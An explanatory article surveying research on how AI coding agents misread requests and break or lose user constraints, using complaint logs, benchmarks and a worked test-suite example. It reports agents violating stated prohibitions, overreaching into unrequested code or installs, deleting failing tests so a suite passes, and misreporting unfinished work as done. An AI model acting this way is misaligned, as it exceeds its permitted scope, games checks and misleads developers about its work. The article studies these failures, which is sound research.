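# Misinterpreted instructions and forgotten constraints in AI agent tasks

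## What it means for an agent to misread or forget an instruction

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and chooses again, often dozens of times before a person looks at the work. Some agent failures are familiar from any software, such as a typo in a command or new code that crashes. In other cases, the agent does competent work on the wrong thing or breaks a rule the user gave it an hour earlier. Most of the evidence about these misunderstandings comes from coding agents in 2025 and 2026, and some of it may not apply to other kinds of work.

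Suppose a developer at an online shop tells a coding agent, "Clean up the test suite, but do not touch the payments module," and then leaves for a meeting. A test suite is a set of small programs that check whether the main code still works as it should. This one has 240 tests, nine of which fail, and its files are a mess. The developer wants a suite she can trust again, but she doesn't write that down because it is obvious to her.

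The agent could read her request too literally. "Clean up" can mean "tidy", so the agent reformats every test file, sorts the imports and gives the tests consistent names. The nine tests that were failing still fail, though it would be hard to point to a word in the request that the agent disobeyed.

The agent could also read the developer's instruction too loosely. The tests for the shopping basket are ugly because the basket code is ugly, so the agent rewrites that code, which makes the tests short and neat. The developer, who asked about tests, comes back to find several hundred changed lines in the program that serves her customers.

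The agent could also replace the developer's goal with a similar one that is easier to check. A clean suite passes, so the agent deletes the nine failing tests to make the suite pass. The remaining 231 tests all pass, but the developer has lost the nine that gave her information.

Finally, the agent could get the task right and still break the condition attached to it. It spends an hour repairing tests correctly. Then a refund test fails because a function in the payments module rounds a sum the wrong way, and the agent corrects the function. The correction may even be a good one, but it still breaks the developer's rule. She gave no reason for the rule and didn't have to. Another team might be halfway through changing that module, or an auditor might be reading it.

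Reformatting the files, rewriting the basket code and deleting the tests all start from a misread goal, meaning that the agent acts on a wrong interpretation of what the user wanted. The edit to payments breaks a constraint, which an agent can do even when it has understood the goal. A constraint is a condition on how the agent does the task, and it stays in force until the user changes it or it no longer applies. "Do not touch the payments module" is a prohibition, a constraint that forbids something. An instruction to "run the tests before each commit" would be a requirement, a constraint that demands something.

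In an execution error on the same request, by contrast, the agent understands the task as the developer meant it and leaves payments alone, but writes the wrong expected value into one of the repaired tests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case, found among 20,574 coding sessions. A developer asked for more thorough tests, and the agent added one that expected the year 1961 where the code returned 1936. In another case, the agent joined two commands with "&&", which the user's version of PowerShell (a Windows command line) did not accept. The paper's definitions of both kinds of mistake require that the agent had "the right intent and the right scope".

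Execution errors usually produce a failed test or a command-line error message that the agent can react to. Any of the four misunderstandings above could occur without an error message. When the agent deletes the failing tests, the output of the test run improves.

### What the user said and what the user meant

Tang and colleagues separate the instruction, which is what the developer explicitly asks for, from the intention, which is what she wants. They take the distinction from a 2024 review of human-AI alignment by Hua Shen and colleagues. The agent that only reformats the files arguably follows the instruction but doesn't do what the developer wants, while the agent that edits payments does neither.

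The two usually differ where the user left a choice open. One developer in their data asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scroll, where more items load as the reader moves down the page, and described this as pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Tang and colleagues say that misread intent is mostly like this, a plausible way of filling in an underspecified request, meaning one that leaves open a choice that matters to the user. "Clean up" is also underspecified, because it leaves open whether the agent should repair tests, merge them, delete them or make them look nicer.

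The categories overlap. An overly loose reading of an instruction can count as misread intent or as overreach, which in their scheme means acting beyond what the developer requested. About two in five overreach episodes are also labeled as misread intent. One developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took the question for a complaint and changed the slides to a 4:3 aspect ratio. The developer had only asked for an explanation and wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape.

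Intentions are also hard to observe. Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only where the developer pushed back in the conversation, since the log contains no other evidence of what the developer wanted. This rule is sensible, but it misses cases where the developer silently undoes the agent's work. It may also count some cases where developers worked out what they wanted only after seeing the result.

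### The agent loop

To see where a meaning or a constraint can go missing, it helps to follow the loop in detail. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's Claude Code works in much the same way. With the test-suite request it would go roughly like this:

1. The software around the model assembles a text for it. In Codex this text holds general instructions, a list of tools, a note on what the agent may do without asking, any standing rules the user has written, the current folder and, at the end, the developer's twelve words.
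2. The model takes in the text and produces output, which is either a message to the user or a tool call, a request for the software to do something. Here the model would probably call for a test run.
3. The software runs the tests and adds the call and its result (nine failures) to the end of the text.
4. The software sends the whole text back to the model, now longer, and the model produces its next output. It might open the first failing test.
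5. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. The loop stops, and the developer reads that her test suite is clean.

For a smaller request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", Anthropic gives an example that takes four passes: run the tests, read two files, edit one and run the tests again, then report. Bigger jobs can chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin mentions the possibility of hundreds before the agent replies. (He counts everything from the user's message to the reply as one "turn", where Anthropic counts each pass through the loop, so figures given in turns don't always compare.)

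The software that does all this around the model is the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context the model sees. Managing the context matters more for instructions. Codex resends the conversation with each call to the model, so for practical purposes an agent "remembers" the payments rule if the rule is somewhere in the text the harness sends. If the harness has left it out, even a very capable model has little chance of following it. The harness also adds its own text. Anthropic mentions that a user may see Claude follow a rule she never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to each commit, because Claude Code put that rule in the context.

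A model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. The limit is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the model's own output counts towards it. Reading one large file can use thousands of tokens. An hour into the job, the six-word payments rule may be followed by a very long stretch of file contents and test results.

When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older part of the history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes, so the agent can continue the task. Anthropic warns that this process, called compaction, may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

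### Standing rule files

Users who don't want to repeat themselves can keep their rules in a file that the harness loads automatically. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and many coding agents use AGENTS.md, a format OpenAI has contributed to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is under the Linux Foundation. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) says such a file can include where the relevant code is, which commands to run, which files need special handling, and what must be true before a change is complete. The developer at the shop could have put her payments rule in this file, under special handling.

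The format is ordinary text with no required fields. A large project can hold many such files, one for each part of the code. OpenAI's main repository had 88 when the Agentic AI Foundation wrote its *AGENTS.md* page. According to that page, the file nearest to the code in question takes precedence. Claude Code instead joins all the CLAUDE.md files it finds into one text, and if two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

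A rule file helps keep a rule in the model's context. Anthropic recommends CLAUDE.md over the opening message for lasting rules because the harness includes the file's content in every request to the model, even after a compaction. But the file cannot block the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* calls these files "context, not enforced configuration" and directs users who want to block an action outright to a different mechanism that runs in the harness.

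### Understood, in view, acted on

The payments rule works only if the agent understands it, the rule is in the text that the model sees when it chooses an action, and the action respects the rule. "Understands" here means that the agent's reading of the rule matches the user's, regardless of what happens inside the model. The second condition is called retention and the third compliance.

The agent may have corrected the rounding function after an hour for any of several reasons. Perhaps the function sits in a shared folder outside the one named "payments", and the agent took the rule to cover only that folder. Even a short prohibition can be ambiguous, since "touch" might or might not include editing the tests for payments or changing a helper that the payments code relies on. Perhaps the agent read the rule correctly at the start, but the harness compacted the history after fifty minutes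 and the summary left the rule out. Or perhaps the rule was still in the text, word for word, and the model fixed the failing function anyway. The developer sees the same changed file in each case. A clearer sentence would have helped in the first case, and putting the rule in CLAUDE.md would probably have helped in the second. It isn't obvious that either would have done much in the third.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes all three kinds of failure in agents working on websites, operating systems and databases and in simulated robotics, so the distinction isn't peculiar to coding. In an example of partial understanding, a user asks an agent to change file permissions "except those of mine", and the agent misreads the exception and changes permissions everywhere. In an example of lost text, a long session pushes earlier notices about who owns which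 file out of the agent's context window. The database example closely resembles the invented request. A user says "never touch the payments schema" (the schema is the layout of the payments tables), and during a later clean-up the agent proposes dropping an index on those tables. The rule is still in the interaction history, but the agent overlooks it.

Wang and colleagues call this last failure "catastrophic forgetting", an unfortunate name when all the text is still in the context window. Their full definition also covers constraints that have drifted out of the window. Tang and colleagues have a similar category, "context loss", which they apply whether the agent had lost the earlier text or just failed to consult it. They probably couldn't have separated the two using chat logs, which record the conversation but not necessarily what the harness sent to the model at each step. A count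 of "forgotten" constraints may well include both constraints the agent no longer had and constraints it had but didn't follow.

Unlike the other two conditions, compliance is something the agent has to manage again at every relevant action. Suppose forty of the agent's actions come near the payments code, and it has a 1% chance of breaking the rule at each one. If the chances are independent (in practice they probably aren't), the agent will break the rule at least once in $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33%, of such tasks, even though it follows the rule at 99% of the relevant actions.

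It is harder to work out which condition failed than to notice that something went wrong. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 episodes for Tang and colleagues agreed 79% of the time on what the agent had done and 65% of the time on why. In about a quarter of all the episodes, the conversation gave no reliable sign of the cause.

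## How often agents misunderstand rather than execute badly

In real coding sessions, developers object more often to agents that break or misread an instruction than to agents that write faulty code. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back against what it had done, or about 0.78 per session. The agent had violated a constraint in 38.33% of those episodes and misread the request in 26.95%. It had written faulty code in 17.82% and issued a malformed command in 2.87%. Agents may not actually fail in these proportions, because the count depends on which failures developers object to. Results mostly differ on benchmarks, where agents work on fixed tasks without a user.

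### Counting complaints

Most of the sessions (14,789) come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories with coding agents as files. Some developers publish these files on GitHub along with their code. The other 5,785 are command-line sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logs from developers who agreed to share them. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. The set overrepresents early adopters and contains little private or corporate work.

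GPT-5.4, a language model, searched each session for breakdowns and recorded each one with quotations from the conversation. It read sessions whole because a complaint may only make sense alongside an instruction from several messages earlier. This first pass produced 29,896 records, many of them unsound. Sometimes the model recorded behaviour as a breakdown when the developer had never complained about it. More often it relied on something outside the log, for instance by claiming that an agent never edited a file when the log didn't include file edits. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 checked each record against its quotations and discarded 46%.

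Two annotators then reviewed 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be genuine. Annotators also checked 30 sessions for episodes the model had missed and rated its coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average. These checks suggest that the episodes themselves are fairly reliable.

The labels are less certain. GPT-5.4 labelled each episode with one or more symptoms (what the agent did wrong) and up to two causes (why). On 100 episodes that two researchers had labelled and discussed, its symptom labels were correct 84% of the time and its cause labels 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 80% for the causes. Tang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 of the sessions. It found a similar number of episodes (362 against GPT-5.4's 340) and a similar mix of symptoms, so the symptom shares are less likely to be specific to one model. But when both models labelled the same episodes,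 they agreed on the cause only 60% of the time.

The symptom shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several symptoms:

| Symptom | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated a constraint the developer had stated | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work, such as claiming that an unfinished task was done | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
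| Misdiagnosed the code or the technical problem | 11.56% |
| Went beyond what the developer had asked for | 10.20% |
| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% |

The top category covers any instruction that the developer stated literally and the agent did not follow, including prohibitions, required steps and rules about how to communicate. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. In another case, the developer wanted a minimal change to let one database column hold empty values, and the agent turned this into a full migration workflow.

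The paper's example of this category doesn't fit the definition very well. An agent repeatedly changed a login system in ways that destroyed or threatened user accounts, and according to the record, it "should have" inferred the constraint. A stricter labeller might have called this misread intent, or perhaps faulty code.

### What the overlaps allow

It is tempting to add up the shares for constraint violations and misread intent and conclude that 65.28% of episodes are misunderstandings. That would only be right if no episode had both labels. In general, the share of episodes with at least one of two labels $A$ and $B$ is

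$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B).$$

Misread intent and constraint violations together cover between 38.33% and 65.28% of episodes, depending on how often both occur in the same episode. The lower figure applies if every episode of misread intent also involved a constraint violation. By the same reasoning, faulty code and malformed commands together cover between 17.82% and 20.69%.

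Other figures in the paper narrow the range for misunderstandings. Only 30.10% of episodes have more than one symptom, and some of these involve other combinations: about 4.0% of all episodes combine overreach with misread intent (39.29% of 10.20%), and about 6.2% combine misreporting with a constraint violation (27.56% of 22.58%). These two groups can hardly overlap, since just 0.54% of episodes have three or more symptoms. At most about 20.4% of episodes could therefore have both a constraint violation and misread intent. Together, the two categories must cover at least 65.28% minus 20.4%, or about 45% of episodes, more than twice the highest possible share for execution errors.

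Misdiagnosing a bug could also be considered a failure of execution. Counting every misdiagnosis as an execution error raises the share of execution errors to at most 32.25%, still well below 45%.

### The errors developers fix without a word

These figures are all shares of complaints, and developers probably don't complain about everything at the same rate. A developer who spots a wrong variable name in new code may just correct it, leaving no trace in the chat. If the agent edits a module she told it to leave alone, she is more likely to say so, if only to stop it from happening again. Tang and colleagues likewise note that their logs capture constraint violations and overreach more completely than small coding errors that developers fix in the editor. Malformed commands may be even harder to count, because the agent often sees the error message and tries again, and the developer has no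 reason to mention it.

With the bounds least favourable to the result, there were about 7,230 episodes of misunderstanding and 3,335 execution errors. For this bias to account for that gap, developers would have to silently fix about 1.2 execution errors for each one they complain about, while complaining about every misunderstanding. With the most favourable bounds, they would have to silently fix about 2.7 per complaint. Neither number seems far-fetched for small bugs, but developers surely also undo some misread requests without comment, which raises the number of silent fixes needed to close the gap.

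There is good evidence that misunderstandings take up more of the corrective conversation between developers and agents than execution errors do, but much weaker evidence that agents misunderstand more often than they write bad code.

### A growing share of a shrinking total

The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted slope is −0.000264 per day, or about one fewer episode for every ten messages after a year. Part of the decline may reflect a change in tools, since command-line sessions have fewer episodes per message than code-editor sessions, and more of them come from the later months.

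Over the same period, constraint violations and misreporting became larger shares of the episodes, while the shares of faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach shrank. Tang and colleagues found that the share of constraint violations grew in both editor and command-line sessions when examined separately, so the change in tools doesn't explain the increase.

Constraint violations can become a larger share of episodes even as agents break fewer constraints. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 messages used to lead to twelve episodes, four of them constraint violations, and now lead to six, three of them constraint violations. The share has risen from a third to a half, but violations per message have dropped by a quarter. Agents may well have improved at both writing code and respecting constraints, but faster at writing code.

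Tang and colleagues suggest that training could be the reason. Model developers can automatically reward code that passes its tests, but it is harder to measure whether an agent respected a user's particular conditions. They also find that constraint violations and faulty code appear in the same session only 0.71 times as often as expected by chance, which they take as a sign that following constraints and writing correct code are distinct abilities. That may be true, but pooling the two kinds of session would produce some of this pattern anyway, since command-line sessions have more constraint violations and less faulty code.

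### Lost instructions and ignored instructions

GPT-5.4 attributed 36.49% of episodes to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received, and only 4.30% to context loss, even though a lot of text piles up in long sessions. It attributed 15.36% to underspecified instructions, 11.11% to acting before looking at the project, 9.47% to doing more than the developer asked for, and 2.44% to default habits that override a stated preference. Another 26.85% had no identifiable cause. Among constraint violations alone, GPT-5.4 labelled 73.68% as instruction-following failures.

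"Instruction-following failure" barely names a cause, though. The codebook reserves this label for cases where the agent did not follow a clear instruction and the labeller sees no sign of a more specific reason, such as ambiguity, lost context, widened scope or an overriding habit. GPT-5.4 judged that the log directly supports 94.18% of these attributions, but a quotation can directly show only that the developer gave an instruction and the agent did something else, not that there was no further reason.

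Saying that the agent "received" the instruction also assumes that the harness had kept it in the model's context, which the chat logs don't show. GPT-5.4 was given only a description of the episode and a few quoted messages in the labelling prompt, so it had little basis for judging how much text lay between an instruction and its violation.

Context loss is such a small category that modest mislabelling would change its share considerably. If a tenth of the instruction-following failures were really cases of lost context, that share would nearly double, from 4.30% to about 8%. The cause labels are correct 72% of the time, so an error of that size is quite possible.

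On the other hand, context loss may really be uncommon in these sessions, many of which are short. The median session has three user messages in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and five in Claude Code. An instruction from two messages ago will often still be in the context window, though a single message can set off a run of tool calls long enough to push it out. Many of these agents probably still had the instruction in context when they broke it, but the logs don't show how many.

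### Benchmarks give different shares

Researchers can avoid relying on complaints by giving agents fixed tasks and examining every failed run. Wang and colleagues did this with HORIZON, a benchmark they built for tasks that require many steps. They collected 3,132 runs by two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed. A model then sorted the failures into seven categories. The largest shares in each domain were:

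| Domain | Failed runs | Planning errors | Other reported shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | 1,282 | 36.7% | instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limits 15.1% |
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% | environment 11.3%, memory limits 6.2% |
| Simulated robotics | 78 | 94.9% | |
| Databases | 53 | 79.3% | false assumptions 7.5% |

A planning error here means that the agent understood the overall goal but chose the wrong steps or put them in the wrong order. An "instruction" error means that the request was unclear or the agent only partly understood it. Instruction errors make up about a quarter of failures for operating systems and, based on the shares of the other error types, at most 13.2% in any other domain. Developers' complaints follow almost the opposite pattern.

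However, HORIZON draws the boundary between the categories differently from Tang and colleagues' study. In one HORIZON example, a user asks for several statistics and the agent works out only one. HORIZON counts this as a planning error, but a developer might well say that the agent hadn't followed her instructions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that forgotten constraints are one of the main problems in long tasks, but their own numbers give little support for this. Forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together account for 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 6.6% of Claude's. Memory limits alone account for 18.3% and 2.2%, so forgetting can't exceed 2.5% for GPT-5-mini or 4.4% for Claude. Forgetting may matter more in the longest tasks, but the published failure shares are broken down only by domain and by model, not by task length. The paper does show that success falls steeply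 as tasks get longer. In the robotics tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 92.6% of the time at the shortest length, then 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew.

All of these shares are rough. One chart attributes 27.5% of all failures to forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions, but the combined share can't be that high if the two models' shares are 20.8% and 6.6%. The 25.9% given for instruction failures in operating systems is also higher than both models' shares (23.4% for Claude and at most 17.7% for GPT-5-mini, after subtracting planning and memory failures). Wang and colleagues compared the judge model with a human annotator on 40 runs and report good agreement (0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two human annotators reached only 0.61 with each other.

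Some older percentages still circulate from MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent system failures that Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the MAST results as 41.77% specification issues, 36.94% misalignment between agents and 21.30% problems with checking the work.

The 41.77% covers more than misunderstandings. It includes disobeying the task specification, which *LumiMAS* (2025) explains as failing to adhere to the task's constraints or requirements, but it also includes agents repeating steps they have already done. The study has also changed over time. An early version, as *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it, covered 150 tasks, while Tang and colleagues cite a version with 1,642 runs. *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages also differ between revisions,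 so it is probably best to treat the 41.77% as a historical result.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, and reported the relevant categories separately. Disobeying the task specification made up 11.8% of the failures, drifting away from the task 7.4%, and failing to ask for clarification 6.8%. These total 26%, about the same as the share of instruction failures in HORIZON's operating-system tasks, though the definitions differ and the similarity may be a coincidence.

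### Do stronger models mostly fail at following instructions?

Results from one coding benchmark seem to support the developers' view. In *SWE-EVO*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave agents the release notes for the next version of a real Python project and asked them to produce that version. Across the 48 tasks, the specification averages about 2,390 words, and the project's own developers changed an average of 21 files. An agent solves a task only if its code passes every relevant test. Le and colleagues conclude that stronger models struggle more with following instructions, while weaker ones struggle more with tools and syntax.

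The evidence on this is thin. The main figure comes from Le and colleagues, who found that over 60% of GPT-5's failures were about following instructions, a category that includes misread requirements. GPT-5 solved 10 of the 48 tasks in this set-up, so the figure describes roughly 23 of 38 failed runs. They don't give the figure for the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which scored higher. GPT-5-mini assigned a single label to each failed run, and Le and colleagues leave a comparison with human labels to future work. That comparison matters because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges can disagree about detailed causes of failure even when given the same inputs and definitions.

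The other models in SWE-EVO don't fit the pattern neatly either. Kimi K2 solved nine tasks, one fewer than GPT-5, and Qwen3-Coder solved seven. Both failed mainly because of incorrect implementation. So the mix of failures may depend on the model family at least as much as on the model's strength.

### What changes when no user is present

The share of failures caused by misunderstanding would probably differ between benchmarks and real projects even if agents behaved identically in both. Benchmark designers remove many unclear requests. Wang and colleagues built their web and operating-system tasks only from ones that GPT-5-mini solved every time, so that later failures would come from the added length rather than from ambiguity. Real developers often start with a vague request and refine it once they see what the agent produces, which gives the agent many more chances to guess wrong and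 adds new constraints along the way. Execution errors count in full on a benchmark whenever they make the run fail, because there is no developer to fix them quietly.

A benchmark run also has nobody to interrupt it. In a real session, the developer can object to a misreading early, the agent can recover, and the log will contain one episode of misread intent. On a benchmark, the agent continues to the end, and the judge may have to choose one label for the whole run. If a misreading led to a bad plan and the plan led to broken code, the judge could reasonably label the run as any of the three.

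Finally, most benchmarks score the end result, usually with tests. The tests in SWE-EVO check that the agent hasn't broken existing behaviour, but they don't measure whether it kept its changes to a minimum. Suppose the online shop's request were a benchmark task, and the agent repaired the nine failing tests properly but also corrected the rounding function in the payments module. All 240 tests would pass. Unless the designer had included a check for edits to payments, the run would count as a success and be left out of the failure analysis.

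## How users write requests and what they leave unstated

Developers seldom describe a whole task to a coding agent in one message. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 11,579 sessions. Only 5.86% of the messages asked the assistant to build something new, while 24.84% asked it to change existing or half-finished code and 24.00% reported that something was broken. GPT-5 mini, a small language model, sorted the messages into 20 kinds, and its labels matched two researchers' labels fairly well on a sample of 400. The study of complaints in 20,574 sessions, also led by Ningzhi Tang, draws partly on the same public chat logs.

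### What a request contains

About a third of the messages (33.77%) had 50 characters or fewer. The shop developer's request to clean up the test suite and leave payments alone is longer than any of these, at 61 characters. Another 9.02% of messages ran past 1,000 characters, often because the developer had pasted in an error log. Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones (1,003 characters versus 499).

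Users usually name the goal and perhaps a relevant file, but not what the finished work should look like or any limits. In one example from *Programming by Chat*, a developer points the assistant to a configuration file and asks it to "set up the database connection". The developer doesn't say how they will judge the result or what the assistant should leave alone.

Of the opening messages, 11.82% gave background information and 7.46% set rules for the assistant's behaviour, such as "only analyze; do not modify the code". The share of messages that set limits is probably higher than 7.46%, because limits on the code itself can fall under a different label. None of the 20 labels covers what the finished work should look like, so it is unclear how often developers describe it.

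Developers who plan to delegate more of the work may give the assistant more rules for its behaviour. In 460 of the 4,864 longer sessions, the developer typically gave a substantial instruction and then mostly wrote things like "continue". Such rules appeared in 11.69% of messages in those sessions, nearly twice the overall rate. This evidence is only suggestive because the groups of sessions overlap a lot.

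These developers mostly worked alone on small public projects, and Tang, Xu and colleagues left out command-line agents, which work more independently. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers those agents in almost 18,000 sessions. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but repeatedly corrects how the agent pursues it. This type was the most common even when the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. Other users made vague requests or changed their goal midway. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, so command-line users don't seem to specify everything at the start either.

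There is little comparable data on agents that shop, browse the web or do office work. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel probably leaves out a lot too, but the percentages above may not apply to such requests.

### Requirements that arrive later

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, measured how much of a task users describe in their opening message. They reconstructed 298 completed tasks from session logs and linked each requirement to the messages that supported it. In 87.6% of the tasks, at least one requirement depended on a later message.

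For 54 of the tasks, they also had a model write the task description from only part of the record. They then checked how many of the known requirements the description fully covered:

| What the model could read | Tasks done in one session | Tasks spread over several sessions |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 49% | 26% |
| First session | 78% | 54% |
| All sessions | 78% | 75% |

Even with the whole record, the model misses some requirements, partly because the grading is strict and partly because the list of requirements includes some questions unrelated to changing code. The first message gave the model about 63% of the requirements it could recover from the whole record for single-session tasks, and 35% for the others. The 298 tasks exclude changes of fewer than 100 lines, and small jobs may well fit into one message more often.

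Some of the late requirements didn't exist at the start. When Lu and colleagues classified what later sessions contributed, 36.8% of the labels were for new behaviour, 27.6% for changing or replacing an earlier requirement, and 18.4% for clarifying one. In one session from *SWE-chat*, a user first wanted to hide a command and later decided to remove it, so a longer opening message would hardly have helped.

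People also seem to recognise what they want more easily than they write it down. Four engineers reviewed reconstructed descriptions of work from their own codebase and accepted the description in all 52 reviews that reached that stage. Claude Code users often interrupt when the agent has finished a plan and is about to carry it out. That step accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls in Baumann and colleagues' data, but it is the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns.

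Users can add requirements during a task only if the agent gives them a chance to. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, runs averaged about seven user messages. But the Kimi model usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could supply the remaining requirements.

### What users leave out

In their study of complaints, Tang and colleagues traced 44.10% of the episodes of misread intent to a gap in the developer's request. These make up about 12% of all the episodes they found. Developers may not specify the scope of the work, design choices, quality standards, permissions, or limits that seem too obvious to mention.

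Scope is how far the work should extend. "Clean up the test suite" leaves open whether the agent may change the code that the tests check. A developer may not notice this gap because she is thinking about the tests, and the code they check only becomes relevant once the agent finds that it makes the tests messy.

Design choices are harder to list in advance. A request to set up a database connection leaves open which library to use, where to keep the password and what should happen when the connection fails. Developers often don't care, and some write "you decide". But a developer may have a preference she notices only when the agent chooses differently.

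Quality standards can go unstated even when everyone on a team agrees on them. Lu and colleagues had a model write quality criteria for each reconstructed task, covering clarity, design and fit with the surrounding code. Engineers at the company whose logs they used endorsed at least 97% of the criteria in each area. The agents saw only the task description, not the criteria. In the company's codebase, 12.6% of the changes that passed the functional tests failed on quality, compared with 2.1% in public projects. The company figure rests on only about 13 changes, all from one model, but it is consistent with an older codebase having more local customs.

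Permissions concern what the agent may do while working toward the goal, such as installing software or publishing the result. In one example from *SWE-chat*, a user asked the agent to update a README file, the introductory page of a project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and resent the request word for word, apparently thinking nothing was missing from it.

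Some limits seem too obvious to state. The shop developer forbade changes to payments, but she didn't tell the agent not to delete tests just because they fail. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) describes a programmer who gave GitHub Copilot a brief request to check some code for errors. Copilot suggested changes to calculation rules that the documentation described as unchangeable, a limit the request hadn't mentioned.

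### Why people leave things out

People normally leave things out in conversation, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work in linguistics and communication that treats this underspecification as a common feature of human language. The philosopher Paul Grice gave a well-known explanation in his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation". Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. If they give more, listeners look for a reason. If the shop developer told a colleague to clean up the tests and not to delete the customer database, the colleague would wonder why the warning was needed.

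How much information is enough depends on what the listener already knows. The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "common ground" for what two people both know and know that they share. Some of it comes from belonging to the same community, so two programmers can assume that both know what a test is for. The rest comes from their shared history. The developer's colleague may have heard on Monday that another team is halfway through changing payments, remember that the last outage began there, or know that the reviewer dislikes large changes.

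An agent has a lot of the first kind of knowledge and very little of the second. It can read the code and any documentation, but it usually starts a new session without knowing what was said at Monday's meeting. A developer can easily overlook this, especially since the agent writes like an experienced colleague.

Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs also argued in 1986 that people in conversation try to minimise their combined effort. A speaker may offer a rough version first and add detail only if the listener seems to need it. Messages such as "Nope, still gray." fit this account. *Programming by Chat* similarly interprets terse failure reports as low-effort attempts that save the developer from diagnosing the problem if the assistant can solve it without more help.

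The same paper contrasts these messages with bug reports to human colleagues, in which detail shows competence and respect for the other person's time. Tang, Xu and colleagues didn't measure such reports, so the contrast is an interpretation. If it is right, people sometimes tell agents less than they would tell a colleague, even though the agent starts with less background.

### How well models guess

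Omissions do no harm if the agent fills them in correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each task, put 10 of them in each prompt, and used scripts and a language model to check the answers against all 20. The language model agreed with human judges 95.6% of the time.

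In 41.1% of combinations of one requirement, one model and one prompt, the model met the requirement in at least 98% of its answers even though the prompt didn't state it. The chance that a single answer meets an unstated requirement would be higher, because the 41.1% excludes requirements that a model meets in, for example, 90% of its answers. Accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt left it out, and 93.1% lower in the worst case.

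By the same strict standard, the models guessed formatting requirements 70.7% of the time, but guessed requirements that apply only under certain conditions 22.9% of the time. One such conditional requirement was to warn travellers about the weather. The models probably knew enough about weather to do this, but they had no sign that the developer wanted it.

These results allow a rough estimate of when an omission is worth the risk. If stating a requirement lowers the chance of a violation from $p_u$ to $p_s$, it saves time on average when

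$$(p_u - p_s) \times \text{repair time} > \text{writing time}.$$

Suppose a requirement takes 20 seconds to write and, treating the average drop as percentage points, writing it lowers the chance of a violation by 0.226. Writing it then saves time on average if a violation would take more than about 88 seconds to repair. A short correction in a chat can take less than that, so leaving the requirement out is reasonable there, but a repair in delegated work may take hours.

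How accurately models guess unstated requirements also varies a lot from one prompt to another. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements a prompt contained, accuracy on unstated requirements had a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice that for stated ones. After they controlled for conflicting requirements, the standard deviation was 7.9% for unstated requirements and 0.8% for stated ones.

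A model update can also make a model stop guessing unstated requirements correctly. Across updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. After an update, users may have to state requirements that they had learned from experience they could leave out.

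Yang and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are much weaker than current ones. In the guessing experiment, o3-mini, the strongest of the three models, guessed more requirements than Llama 3.3, so current models probably guess better, though it is less clear that their guesses are steadier. Each of the three tasks also requires a single answer rather than a long series of actions. Yang and colleagues kept a requirement if just one of three annotators considered it important, so some of the requirements that models missed may matter to few users.

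### Writing the rules down once

Many projects now keep their standing expectations in a rule file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) cites a survey of 2,303 such files and reports that more than 40,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format.

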